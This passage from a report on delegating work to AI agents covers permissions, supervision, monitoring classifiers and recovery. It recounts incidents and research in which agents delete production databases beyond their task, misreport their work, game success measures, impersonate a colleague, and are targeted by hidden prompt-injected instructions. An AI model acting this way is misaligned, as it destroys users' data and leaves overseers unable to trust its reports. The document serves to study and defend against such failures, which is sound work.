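The task was to draft *and send* the email, so the agent had not gone beyond its instructions. One student admitted telling it to send the email, but still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". The students seem to have wanted a second chance to say no at the last step. Telling an agent to send an email that doesn't exist yet gives weaker permission than approving the finished text.

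Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust more because an action is irreversible and visible to others than because the stakes are high. But in the high-stakes task, the agent only had to identify the right file and submitted nothing, so the student could still check its answer. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways and that separating the causes would take another experiment.

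The sample is also narrow. All 20 participants were computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech, paid $20 for about 45 minutes. They had all used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. Their reactions might have been stronger if a real professor had received the email. The reactions might also have faded after a month of daily use, when confirming every message would have become tedious.

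Even so, the study supports listing preparing something and committing to it as separate actions in delegation agreements. Fifteen of the students asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. Pochampally and colleagues propose settings for each type of action, such as always asking before sending an email, never asking before searching files, and asking once before writing files. They warn that too many settings could lead people to allow everything or block everything. Confirmation prompts are also less effective when people don't read them.

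### Permissions that follow the task

An agreement written into an agent's instructions works only if the agent follows it. A permission is a technical control, so the payment system or database blocks any action the agent isn't allowed to take. An agent usually proves its permissions with a token, a string of characters that works like a key.

Permissions should be wider for actions that are easy to undo. Suppose the refund desk holds every payment for a day, and the courier's overnight updates reveal 70% of the wrong decisions in time to reverse them at negligible cost. An undetected mistake costs as much as before, but the average mistake now costs only 30% of the amount claimed. The limit on what the agent can settle alone could then rise from about $19 to about $63, even though its accuracy is unchanged. No similar adjustment would justify letting the agent erase the firm's order records,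 which it never needs to do.

Permissions should also expire when the task ends, like Alice's authority to trade between two set times. If the supervisor means to let the agent make bank transfers for only one week to clear a backlog, but sets no end date, the permission will still work months later, when the agent is doing something else and the supervisor has forgotten about it. Anyone who finds the access token can also use it to make transfers.

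When a delegate passes work on, the next delegate should get only the authority its part requires, and never more than the first delegate has. If the refund agent asks a second agent to look up tracking records, the second agent needs permission to read those records but not to make payments. A forged courier page with the hidden instruction "approve this refund" might fool the second agent, but that agent still couldn't send money.

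Spending limits have to be divided too. If the refund agent, with its $400 a day, could give three other agents $400 each, the four could spend $1,600 a day. If it gives each of them $100, it should have only $100 left for itself.

An agent can get around limits on its own permissions if another agent with broader permissions will act for it. For example, an agent that can't change bank details could ask the accounts department's agent to do it. If the accounts system checks only that the request came from its own agent, the change goes through. Security engineers call this the confused-deputy problem. To prevent it, the accounts system needs to identify the original requester and refuse anything that requester couldn't do directly.

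With narrow permissions, somebody has to work out what each task needs, and an agent that lacks something it needs will stop and ask. People create broad, permanent tokens to avoid these interruptions.

### The PocketOS deletion

Such a token led to serious damage at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the incident to 24 April 2026, and the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes how it happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

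The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of its software. It hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion required a token, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the Railway account.

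The agent sent a single deletion request. Railway's system accepted it without asking for confirmation, and within nine seconds the live production database was gone. Crane wrote that the backups had gone with it and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

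Crane published this account about 30 hours after the deletion, and it turned out to be too pessimistic, because Railway recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports for ABC News that Crane confirmed the recovery that Sunday, and that both he and Railway's chief executive say it took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's explanation that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer, but that Railway kept separate disaster copies at another site. PocketOS's customers lost access to their records for more than a day but did not permanently lose three months of data.

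Crane and Railway also disagree about tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token had unrestricted access. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but concedes that the set-up process didn't make this choice obvious. Railway is defending its product here, but customers can easily check whether those options exist. Crane still has a point, because these limits restrict only where a token works. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that a user authorises, and describes no ordinary token that could change domains but not delete data.

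The two accounts agree that a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but that a deletion requested by software took effect at once. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer the same thing about a volume deleted on 13 April. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletion requests from software.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the rules it had broken. Many reports called this a confession. Live Science cautions that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training and the conversation, without truly understanding the consequences, so it is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. The main rule the agent quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, but deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. A broader rule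 against deleting any stored data would have applied more clearly.

Several terms or technical limits could have stopped the deletion or made it harmless:

| Term or limit | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| "Stop and report if a credential doesn't work" | The agent stops at the mismatch, if it obeys |
| "Use only credentials issued for this task" | The agent leaves the token alone, if it obeys |
| No access to files outside the task | The agent never finds the token |
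| A token that can only change domains | Railway refuses the request |
| A token that expires after the domain work | Railway refuses the request |
| Confirmation that only a person can give | The request waits for someone at PocketOS |
| A 48-hour delay on deletions | PocketOS cancels the deletion |

The two written terms are the easiest to add, but they work only if the agent follows them, and this agent had just made a bad decision. Crane had given it safety rules and concluded that such rules are only advisory. The token limits would have worked whatever the agent decided. The delay would also have worked if someone had noticed in time, which is likely when a live database suddenly disappears.

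Abdelwahab similarly concludes that tokens should match the task and that destructive actions should be reversible. Railway now offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, limited to projects the user chooses. His claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because an agent can still misuse a permitted tool on a permitted project.

### Limits set by law

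The law limits which decisions a delegator can hand over. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

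A decision may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person approves everything the software proposes. Under European regulators' guidance, that person must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Refusing a $20 refund probably isn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but using the same software to refuse someone credit could be.

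Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for their own over-reliance on them, override their output and stop them. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. A refund agent that only settles customers' claims is probably not high-risk, but one that assigns claims to clerks based on their individual behaviour, or monitors their performance, could be, because the Act lists those uses as high-risk.

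These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law in force since July postponed them. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and managing workers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", covers firing and disciplining employees. It became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, summarised the bill as a ban on relying *solely* on AI for such decisions. The final law has a lower threshold, with requirements that apply when an employer relies "primarily" on an automated system's output, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

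From 1 July 2027, when an employer relies primarily on the system for a decision, a person must corroborate it using the information behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel records and witness interviews. The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output. The employee can ask for a description of their data that the system used. A bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would also have covered hiring, promotion, job assignments and independent contractors. Because the law doesn't cover independent contractors, many ride-hailing drivers probably get no protection from it.

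The measure could protect a refund clerk in California whose error rate rose only because the AI agent now sends her the harder claims. If software recommended firing her because of her error rate, a reviewer would have to look at the information behind it. If the reviewer found the rate misleading, the firm could not use it to fire her.

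## Supervising the work and noticing failure

Permissions can stop an agent from doing things it should never do, but it can still fail while staying within them. The refund agent is allowed to settle small claims alone, so no technical limit stops it from sending $18 to the wrong customer. Somebody has to catch such mistakes, and a delegator can do this by approving each action before the agent takes it, approving a plan and then watching the agent work, or checking the result afterwards.

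### Approving each action

Approving each action lets the delegator refuse it before any harm occurs, but this requires the delegator's attention at every step, and the agent has to wait for each answer. Suppose settling a missing-parcel claim takes six actions, such as looking up the order and fetching the courier's record, and each approval takes ten cents' worth of a clerk's time. Supervision then costs 60 cents a claim, more than the 50 cents the desk pays to have someone review the finished decision. A claim that arrives overnight also waits until morning.

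This method misses failures that no single action reveals. If the agent looks up the wrong customer's order and then pays an $18 refund on it, both requests look normal. The prompt may also not show what the action will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, which tells the user very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The paper analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not show the command's effect. Some reports counted as both.

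Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they gradually became less careful, clicking through familiar prompts without reading them and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time.

Researchers call such lapses complacency and automation bias. Complacency means checking a machine too little because it usually works. Automation bias means letting a machine's output replace one's own judgement, and so missing problems it didn't flag or following its wrong advice despite evidence against it. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that both problems affect experts as well as novices. A refund clerk who approves claims while answering the phone is therefore at risk even if she is experienced.

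### What a 97% approval rate means

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In March the company had put the figure at 93%. Anthropic thinks that many users click "approve" by reflex, but the approval rate cannot show this by itself. Suppose a user should refuse a share *b* of all requests, catches a share *c* of those, and wrongly refuses a share *f* of the good ones. The user then refuses

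*b·c* + (1 − *b*)·*f*

of all requests. If *f* is zero and 3% of requests are bad, a perfectly attentive user refuses 3%. A user who catches only 15% of bad requests also refuses 3%, provided that 20% are bad. Both approve 97%.

Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently read some of them. But comparing plans with prompts gives weak evidence that users pay little attention to prompts, because users can reject a harmless plan if they prefer another approach.

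A better test is to insert a request that everyone should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for.

Testers refused the dangerous commands in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it had let through. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

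So there is evidence of poor review, even though most real requests are probably safe. Fatigue can explain only part of it, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. Some may not have understood the command, and none risked losing their own work, so a programmer whose own database was at stake might check more carefully.

At the refund desk, such poor review would make delegating more expensive than having clerks do the work by hand. The desk's average cost with review is $5.70 − $4.60*c*, where *c* is again the share of failures the reviewer catches. At the assumed 80%, the cost is $2.02, as before. At 13.6% it is $5.07, only slightly less than the $5.20 it costs to skip review, and at 5% it is $5.47. Manual work, at $4.00, is cheaper once the reviewer catches less than 37% of failures.

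### Is automatic review any better?

In Claude Code's auto mode, the user delegates approval as well as the work. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the built-in starting mode in the terminal and the code editor VS Code.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and reports that its business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for review). The test also probably overstated how well the classifier works. The classifier checks whether an action fits what the user asked for, so it can recognise a dangerous command inserted into an unrelated job more easily than an agent exceeding its instructions while trying to help.

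In an earlier test, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* from March, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude Code had actually attempted while working for Anthropic's staff. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the researchers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. Someone who says "clean up the PR", for example, has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

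Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. An AI model rated the harm in each session and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious unrequested harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flag, so flagging more harmless sessions in auto mode would make its rate look lower.

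Independent evidence is less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier version of auto mode missed 81% of unsafe actions in tasks that deliberately left the permitted scope or the risk unclear. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, partly in response to attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company it worked with. In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. Willison (2026), who blogs about software, would like more independent confirmation of that result. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

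Human reviewers can do much better than the testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and spent an average of 142 seconds supervising.

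It probably helped that Yan's study used only 18 prompts and that each described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. The actions were also much less dangerous than the ones in Anthropic's test. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have welcomed, but only seven let it announce their trip publicly. Yan's study does not show how well automatic review blocks overreach, because the automatic version referred all seven of these actions to a person.

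Yan also tested standing rules by having 35 people choose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, but the study can't establish that. Yan also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment.

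### Approving a plan and then watching

A delegator can instead read the agent's plan once, approve it, and step in only if the work goes wrong. This takes fewer decisions, and a plan shows more about the agent's intentions than a single command. The delegator still has to watch the work and recognize when it is going wrong.

Experienced Claude Code users tend to move towards watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports these differences, where a turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops:

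| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but users who no longer see prompts can object only by interrupting, so more interruptions need not mean more scrutiny overall. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder work that needs more correction. The data can't show how many failures nobody interrupted.

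The agent can also stop by itself. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and on the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Claude classified the reasons for the stops and interruptions:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add missing context or corrections | 32% |
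| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To request missing logins or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they wanted | 5% |

Claude Code asks more questions on harder work, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments, and an overconfident agent asks too rarely.

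Watching an agent work is most useful for catching slow failures. A user can notice that an agent has spent 20 minutes on a two-minute job, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to step in. Watching is also less useful if the agent departs from its plan without saying so, because a user who has approved the plan may assume the agent is following it.

Anthropic uses its data to argue against laws that would require people to approve every action. It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor the work and intervene when necessary. The company would benefit from such rules, but the evidence on prompts partly supports its position, since mandatory approval adds little protection if nobody reads the prompt. For fast, irreversible actions, though, people need to be able to intervene before the action happens.

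### Checking the result

Checking the result costs the same no matter how many steps the agent took. At the refund desk, it costs 50 cents per claim. But when work is hard to verify, checking it can cost as much as doing it.

A reviewer who sees only the result will miss harm done along the way. A refund may be correct even though the agent used a login it wasn't meant to have, emailed the customer four times or spent $15 of computing on an $18 claim. The review may also come too late to undo the harm. In Anthropic's February analysis, 0.8% of the actions that customers' agents took with Claude appeared irreversible. At that rate, a job of 200 actions would include 1.6 irreversible ones on average.

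Since only an estimated 0.8% of actions are irreversible, the delegator could combine the three methods. If the agent asks for approval only before irreversible actions, she reads one or two prompts in that job instead of 200. She can spend more time on each and check the other actions by looking at the result. This depends on the software correctly identifying irreversible actions. Claude made the 0.8% estimate by judging each action together with the conversation before it. Anthropic couldn't reliably link the actions into whole jobs, so the estimate may miss harm that builds up over several steps. The refund desk's agreement already requires approval for claims over $20, and the supervisor could also watch for claims that take unusually long.

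### How delegated work goes wrong

Delegators need to know how agents fail before they can decide what to look for. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied the failures people describe in public. They collected 163,487 posts that 82,951 users wrote in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. Most of the communities focus on programming with AI or running AI models.

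Mittal and colleagues first read posts from each community until they had found 15 that described a failure, and sorted the resulting 120 posts into categories. They then had an AI model search larger samples for failures that fitted none of the categories, and reviewed its suggestions. This added six categories, for a total of 23 in seven groups. Finally, they used the model to label the whole collection, and found 4,367 posts that reported 6,623 separate instances of failure.

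The researchers counted problems with how an agent handled a task, such as doing more than the user asked. They excluded cases in which the agent wasn't capable enough, so their definition is narrower than a supervisor's would be. Two of the researchers labelled 95 posts without seeing the model's answers. Measured against their agreed labels, the model was right about 95% of the failures it reported but found only about 66% of those present.

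| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time and resources | 29.0% | An agent stuck in a loop tried to stop itself 294 times |
| Not following instructions or a plan | 26.8% | An agent proposed a new email service when one already existed |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | An agent said it couldn't send email although it had an email connection |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | An agent that was supposed to give advice began rewriting the text |
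| Poor social conduct | 6.8% | An agent gave wrong answers confidently |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | An agent revealed customers' names and reservation times |
| Gaming the measure of success | 1.9% | An agent marked support tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed it |

The largest category, at 15.4% of instances, was continuing to run without making progress. The refund agent would fail this way if it requested the same unavailable courier page all night, though it would look busy from outside. Agents can also waste resources while making progress. One agent called an AI model separately for each of 50 items that a simple lookup could have handled.

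Ignoring an explicit instruction made up 13.0% of instances, and departing from the expected work, such as an approved plan, made up another 11.5%. Suppose the refund agent plans to check the courier's record and then decide. If the record loads slowly and the agent decides from the customer's description instead, the finished claim may look the same as any other.

In another 10.3%, the agent misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. The new code was there, but nothing used it. At the refund desk, the equivalent would be a claim file marked "customer notified" when no email had been sent. This failure is especially hard to catch for a delegator who supervises by reading the agent's summary, because the summary itself is wrong.

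Some agents did work outside the task (7.5%) or took consequential actions without asking (4.2%), while others asked for permission they didn't need (1.2%). A supervisor who responds to every overreach by requiring more approvals may get less overreach but more unnecessary requests.

Over the 18 months, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% of the reported instances, while the share involving time and resources rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents have become better at following instructions and that people now give them longer jobs, which offer more opportunities for waste. Because these are shares of a total, a fall in one group raises the combined share of the others, even if those failures are no more frequent than before.

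### Why the number of posts doesn't measure frequency

Nobody knows how many successful tasks those Reddit posts leave out. People are more likely to write about a failure if it is strange, costly or infuriating, and they can't write about one they never noticed. Mittal and colleagues therefore used Reddit to find kinds of failure, and ran a separate study to estimate how many users had experienced each.

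In July and August 2026 they surveyed 73 people who often delegated work to AI agents. Almost half worked in software engineering and about a third in research. Each person first described a failure from memory. They then read short scenarios for five of the 23 categories and said whether each had happened to them, was plausible or was implausible. They also rated how serious each failure was, how easy it would be to notice, and whether they would delegate again. This produced 365 sets of ratings.

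Only 36 of the 73 people recalled a specific delegation failure unaided, and their examples covered 14 categories. When people were shown scenarios, each category was recognised by at least some of them. For example, nobody had mentioned flattery or excessive apology from memory, but 13 of the 16 people shown a scenario about it had experienced it.

The ranking of categories by number of posts had almost no relationship to the ranking by experience. The rank correlation (ρ) was 0.03, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Running without progress was common on both measures, and 11 of 17 people had experienced it. But only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so even that result is compatible with a true share from about 41% to 83% among similar users. The question "Has this ever happened to you?" also measures how many people have met a failure, not how often it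 happens per task.

### Serious failures seem harder to notice

Across the 23 categories, participants tended to rate more severe failures as harder to notice (ρ = −0.61). Failures rated both severe and hard to notice included bypassing security controls, acting without necessary approval, giving other agents too much authority and reporting work that the agent hadn't done. Participants considered needless requests for permission and stopping too early much less serious.

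This pattern comes from opinions about written scenarios, so it doesn't show how many failures people catch. A respondent may have rated a failure as severe partly because it would be hard to notice. People who had experienced a failure also thought it easier to notice than people who found it plausible but hadn't experienced it. Experience may teach people what to look for, or people who never noticed a failure may have reported that it never happened to them. The researchers' data can't distinguish between these explanations.

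Still, the pattern is plausible, because a clerk sees flattery as soon as she reads the agent's reply but has to check another system to discover that the agent used someone else's login. A supervisor who judges the agent by the problems she notices will therefore tend to see the milder ones.

### Evidence that does not depend on the agent's report

The safest evidence comes from systems the agent cannot edit. If the agent wrote "refund paid" in the claim file, that note is only the agent's own report, but the payment company's record is independent.

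| Possible failure | What to check at the refund desk |
|---|---|
| Running without progress | The computing bill and time per claim, against the number of refunds and refusals actually issued |
| Departing from the plan | The order database's and courier's logs, to see whether the agent requested the right records before it decided |
| Reporting work it didn't do | The payment company's record of each refund and the mail server's record of each reply |
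| Exceeding its authority | Logs of refused logins, changed bank details and records opened for customers without a claim |
| Gaming the measure of success | Repeat contacts and complaints from customers whose claims the agent closed |

Software can easily make several of these comparisons for every claim. For example, it can list each claim that the agent marked as paid but that has no matching payment. A person then reads only the mismatches. This is usually more practical than reading the agent's full log, which Mittal and colleagues describe as cumbersome because it lists events in order without relating them to what the user delegated. They recommend that agent software also provide evidence such as screenshots or short video replays of the work.

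Anthropic applies a similar principle in auto mode. The classifier sees the user's messages and the actions that the agent wants to take, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve something. In tests on overreach, the classifier did worse when it could also read the explanations and tool output. But without them, if an agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a system or made it up.

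Independent records can confirm that something happened without showing that it was right. The payment company can confirm that $18 went to a customer, but the desk needs the courier's record to confirm that the parcel was missing.

The supervisor can also measure how well the reviewer notices failures by planting some, as Anthropic did with its testers. She could add 50 wrong decisions to the review queue over a month, with their payments blocked. If the reviewer catches 40, the true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%, which supports the 80% in the desk's calculation. The planted decisions should include easy and difficult errors, since a reviewer who notices an $18,000 refund may still miss a forged receipt for $18.

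## Containing a failure and finding its cause

Once somebody notices a failure, the delegator has to keep it from getting worse before looking into why it happened. Suppose the refund agent looks up the wrong order, pays $18 to a customer who never made a claim, and emails her to say the money is on its way. The accounts team notices the payment the next morning, but nobody knows yet whether this is a single mistake or one of many.

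### The first six steps

The supervisor should respond in this order:

1. Stop further actions, including queued payments and emails, scheduled jobs, and any other agents working on this agent's instructions.
2. Withdraw the agent's credentials. Closing the program does not cancel its access tokens, and anything else that holds a copy can still use them.
3. Preserve the record. This means copying the instructions, the agent's messages, and what went into and came out of each tool, and noting the model version.
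4. Establish the actual state of files, accounts and messages from evidence that does not depend on the agent, such as the payment company's and mail server's records.
5. Undo whatever is still reversible.
6. Diagnose the cause.

The supervisor needs to copy the record before undoing anything, because restoring an earlier state can erase the evidence. She also needs to know the actual state, because a repair based on a wrong belief about it causes a second failure. For example, if the $18 payment never went through, reclaiming it would take $18 of the customer's own money. A payment due to leave within the hour can't wait for this, so she should cancel it as part of the first step.

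The fourth step requires outside records because a failed run can end with a fluent message and no error. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied such silent failures in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. They judged success by the final state of the database. An AI model that read the transcripts instead did no better than chance at telling failed runs from successful ones. They tried only one model with one prompt, but they cite another study in which none of five AI judges scored above 0.65 AUROC (guessing scores 0.5).

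### Checkpoints, compensation and staging

There are three main ways to make an action undoable. A checkpoint is a saved copy of an earlier state that the delegator can restore. A compensating action offsets something that nobody can erase. A staged action is one that the system prepares but holds back until somebody confirms it. They have different effects on the mistaken refund:

| | Checkpoint | Compensating action | Staged action |
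|---|---|---|---|
| Claim file | Returns to how it was before the decision | A clerk adds a correction | The decision stays a draft |
| $18 payment | No effect | The firm asks for the money back | The desk cancels the payment before it leaves |
| Email to the customer | No effect | The firm sends a second email | The desk deletes the email unsent |

Restoring a checkpoint can make matters worse, because the claim file goes back to "unpaid" while the customer keeps the $18. An agent that picks up the file again may then pay a second time. *ACRFence* (2026) explains that this can happen with a bank transfer if the restored agent writes a new reference number and the bank accepts the repeated request as a new payment. Google's documentation for its agent-building kit warns that rewinding an agent can't undo effects outside it.

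Compensation has a long history in databases. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting long database jobs, which kept shorter ones waiting, into sequences of smaller transactions called sagas. The system guarantees either that all the transactions in a saga succeed or that it runs compensating transactions to amend the part already done. Amending that work doesn't necessarily erase its effects. The refund desk may get its $18 back, but it can't unsend the first email, and the customer may still be annoyed after reading the second. She may also refuse to return the money. If a clerk spends $3 worth of time asking for it, the request needs at least a one-in-six chance of working to cover its cost.

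Staging avoids these problems, but honest customers have to wait longer for their money. If the desk holds payments for a day, it should hold the emails too, or it may cancel a payment it has already promised in writing.

A system can combine these methods. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as returning an agent to a checkpoint and then running a compensating action for each outside effect since that checkpoint. This works only if the system has kept a list of those effects and each one has a compensating action.

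### What agents with undo achieve

STRATUS, a system from 2025, uses several AI agents to repair faults in cloud software. According to *POLAR* (2026), an undo agent records the actions in each attempted repair, and the system uses a severity score to decide whether to keep or reverse the repair. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that STRATUS's success rate on two benchmarks was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. That figure compares whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from undoing failed repairs. The method also fails if an agent can game the severity score.

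*SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to groups of agents by pairing each operation with a compensating one. According to *POLAR*, a language model writes the compensating actions when it plans the work, and the system runs them in reverse order after a failure. The model could also get a compensating action wrong, and *POLAR* objects that people can audit the rollback only afterward. For routine work such as refunds, the supervisor could approve a short list of compensating actions in advance.

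More recent systems try to keep the agent and its environment consistent. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, and keeps a memory of the failed attempt for the agent to use when it continues. But rollback is still rare in research on agents with long-term memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found some form of rollback in only 27, and even fewer could reverse external effects such as payments.

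Recovery is especially difficult when the agent doesn't know whether its action worked. Suppose a refund goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. Repeating the request could pay the customer twice, and giving up could leave her unpaid if the refund had failed. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) created this fault in 12 workflows, such as subscription renewals and wire transfers, and ran each workflow with and without it. Agents succeeded in 84% of the normal runs. Where an agent had succeeded normally, it recovered from the lost confirmation only 47% of the time. When the software repeated failed requests, 53% of runs produced duplicate effects.

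One remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. The keys prevented all duplicates in the three workflows whose services supported them. The 53% depends heavily on which services the researchers chose, because automatic repetition caused a duplicate every time in five unprotected workflows. The main test also used two small models, though Sah and colleagues report a similar gap with commercial ones. The refund desk could build the key from the claim number. If the agent creates a new key for each attempt, the payment company can't recognise the repeat.

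Restoring an agent to an earlier state may also leave the cause of the failure in place. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. Claude estimated from the records that restoring the agents' own state to just before the first fault would have been enough in 35 runs, and that in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again.

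### The Replit incident

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building software with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs code from instructions in ordinary language. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. A code freeze, which prohibits changes to the software, was also in force. Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day he discovered the agent had deleted a live company database.

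Lemkin questioned the agent about it. SFist (2025) reports that the agent described a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and said it had "panicked". It also told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He seems to have believed this at first, but LatestLY reproduces a later post in which he wrote that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) says instead that he recovered the data manually. Both accounts say he got the data back. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* entry still refers to significant data loss, which is hard to reconcile with the recovery. The entry also says that the agent's false claim delayed the recovery.

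Lemkin could have checked the claim in Replit's documentation. The Stack quotes a passage saying that a rollback reverses database changes. The passage refers to the development environment, but Replit did not yet automatically separate that environment from live databases. The passage also says that a rollback discards later edits and the conversation with the agent. Anyone who rolled back before copying that conversation could lose part of the record of what went wrong.

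Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or didn't know about the recovery options. Either way, a delegator shouldn't rely on a failed agent to assess the damage, just as they shouldn't rely on the PocketOS agent's "confession" to explain the cause. Leading questions can make a failed agent's answers worse. Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" An agent that tends to agree with its user may simply elaborate on that description.

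The agent can still help by listing the commands it ran, the accounts it used and the places where backups might exist, but someone has to check each item. A false report of permanent loss can also do damage, because people may start rebuilding the data and overwrite recoverable copies. An agent can also understate a problem. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

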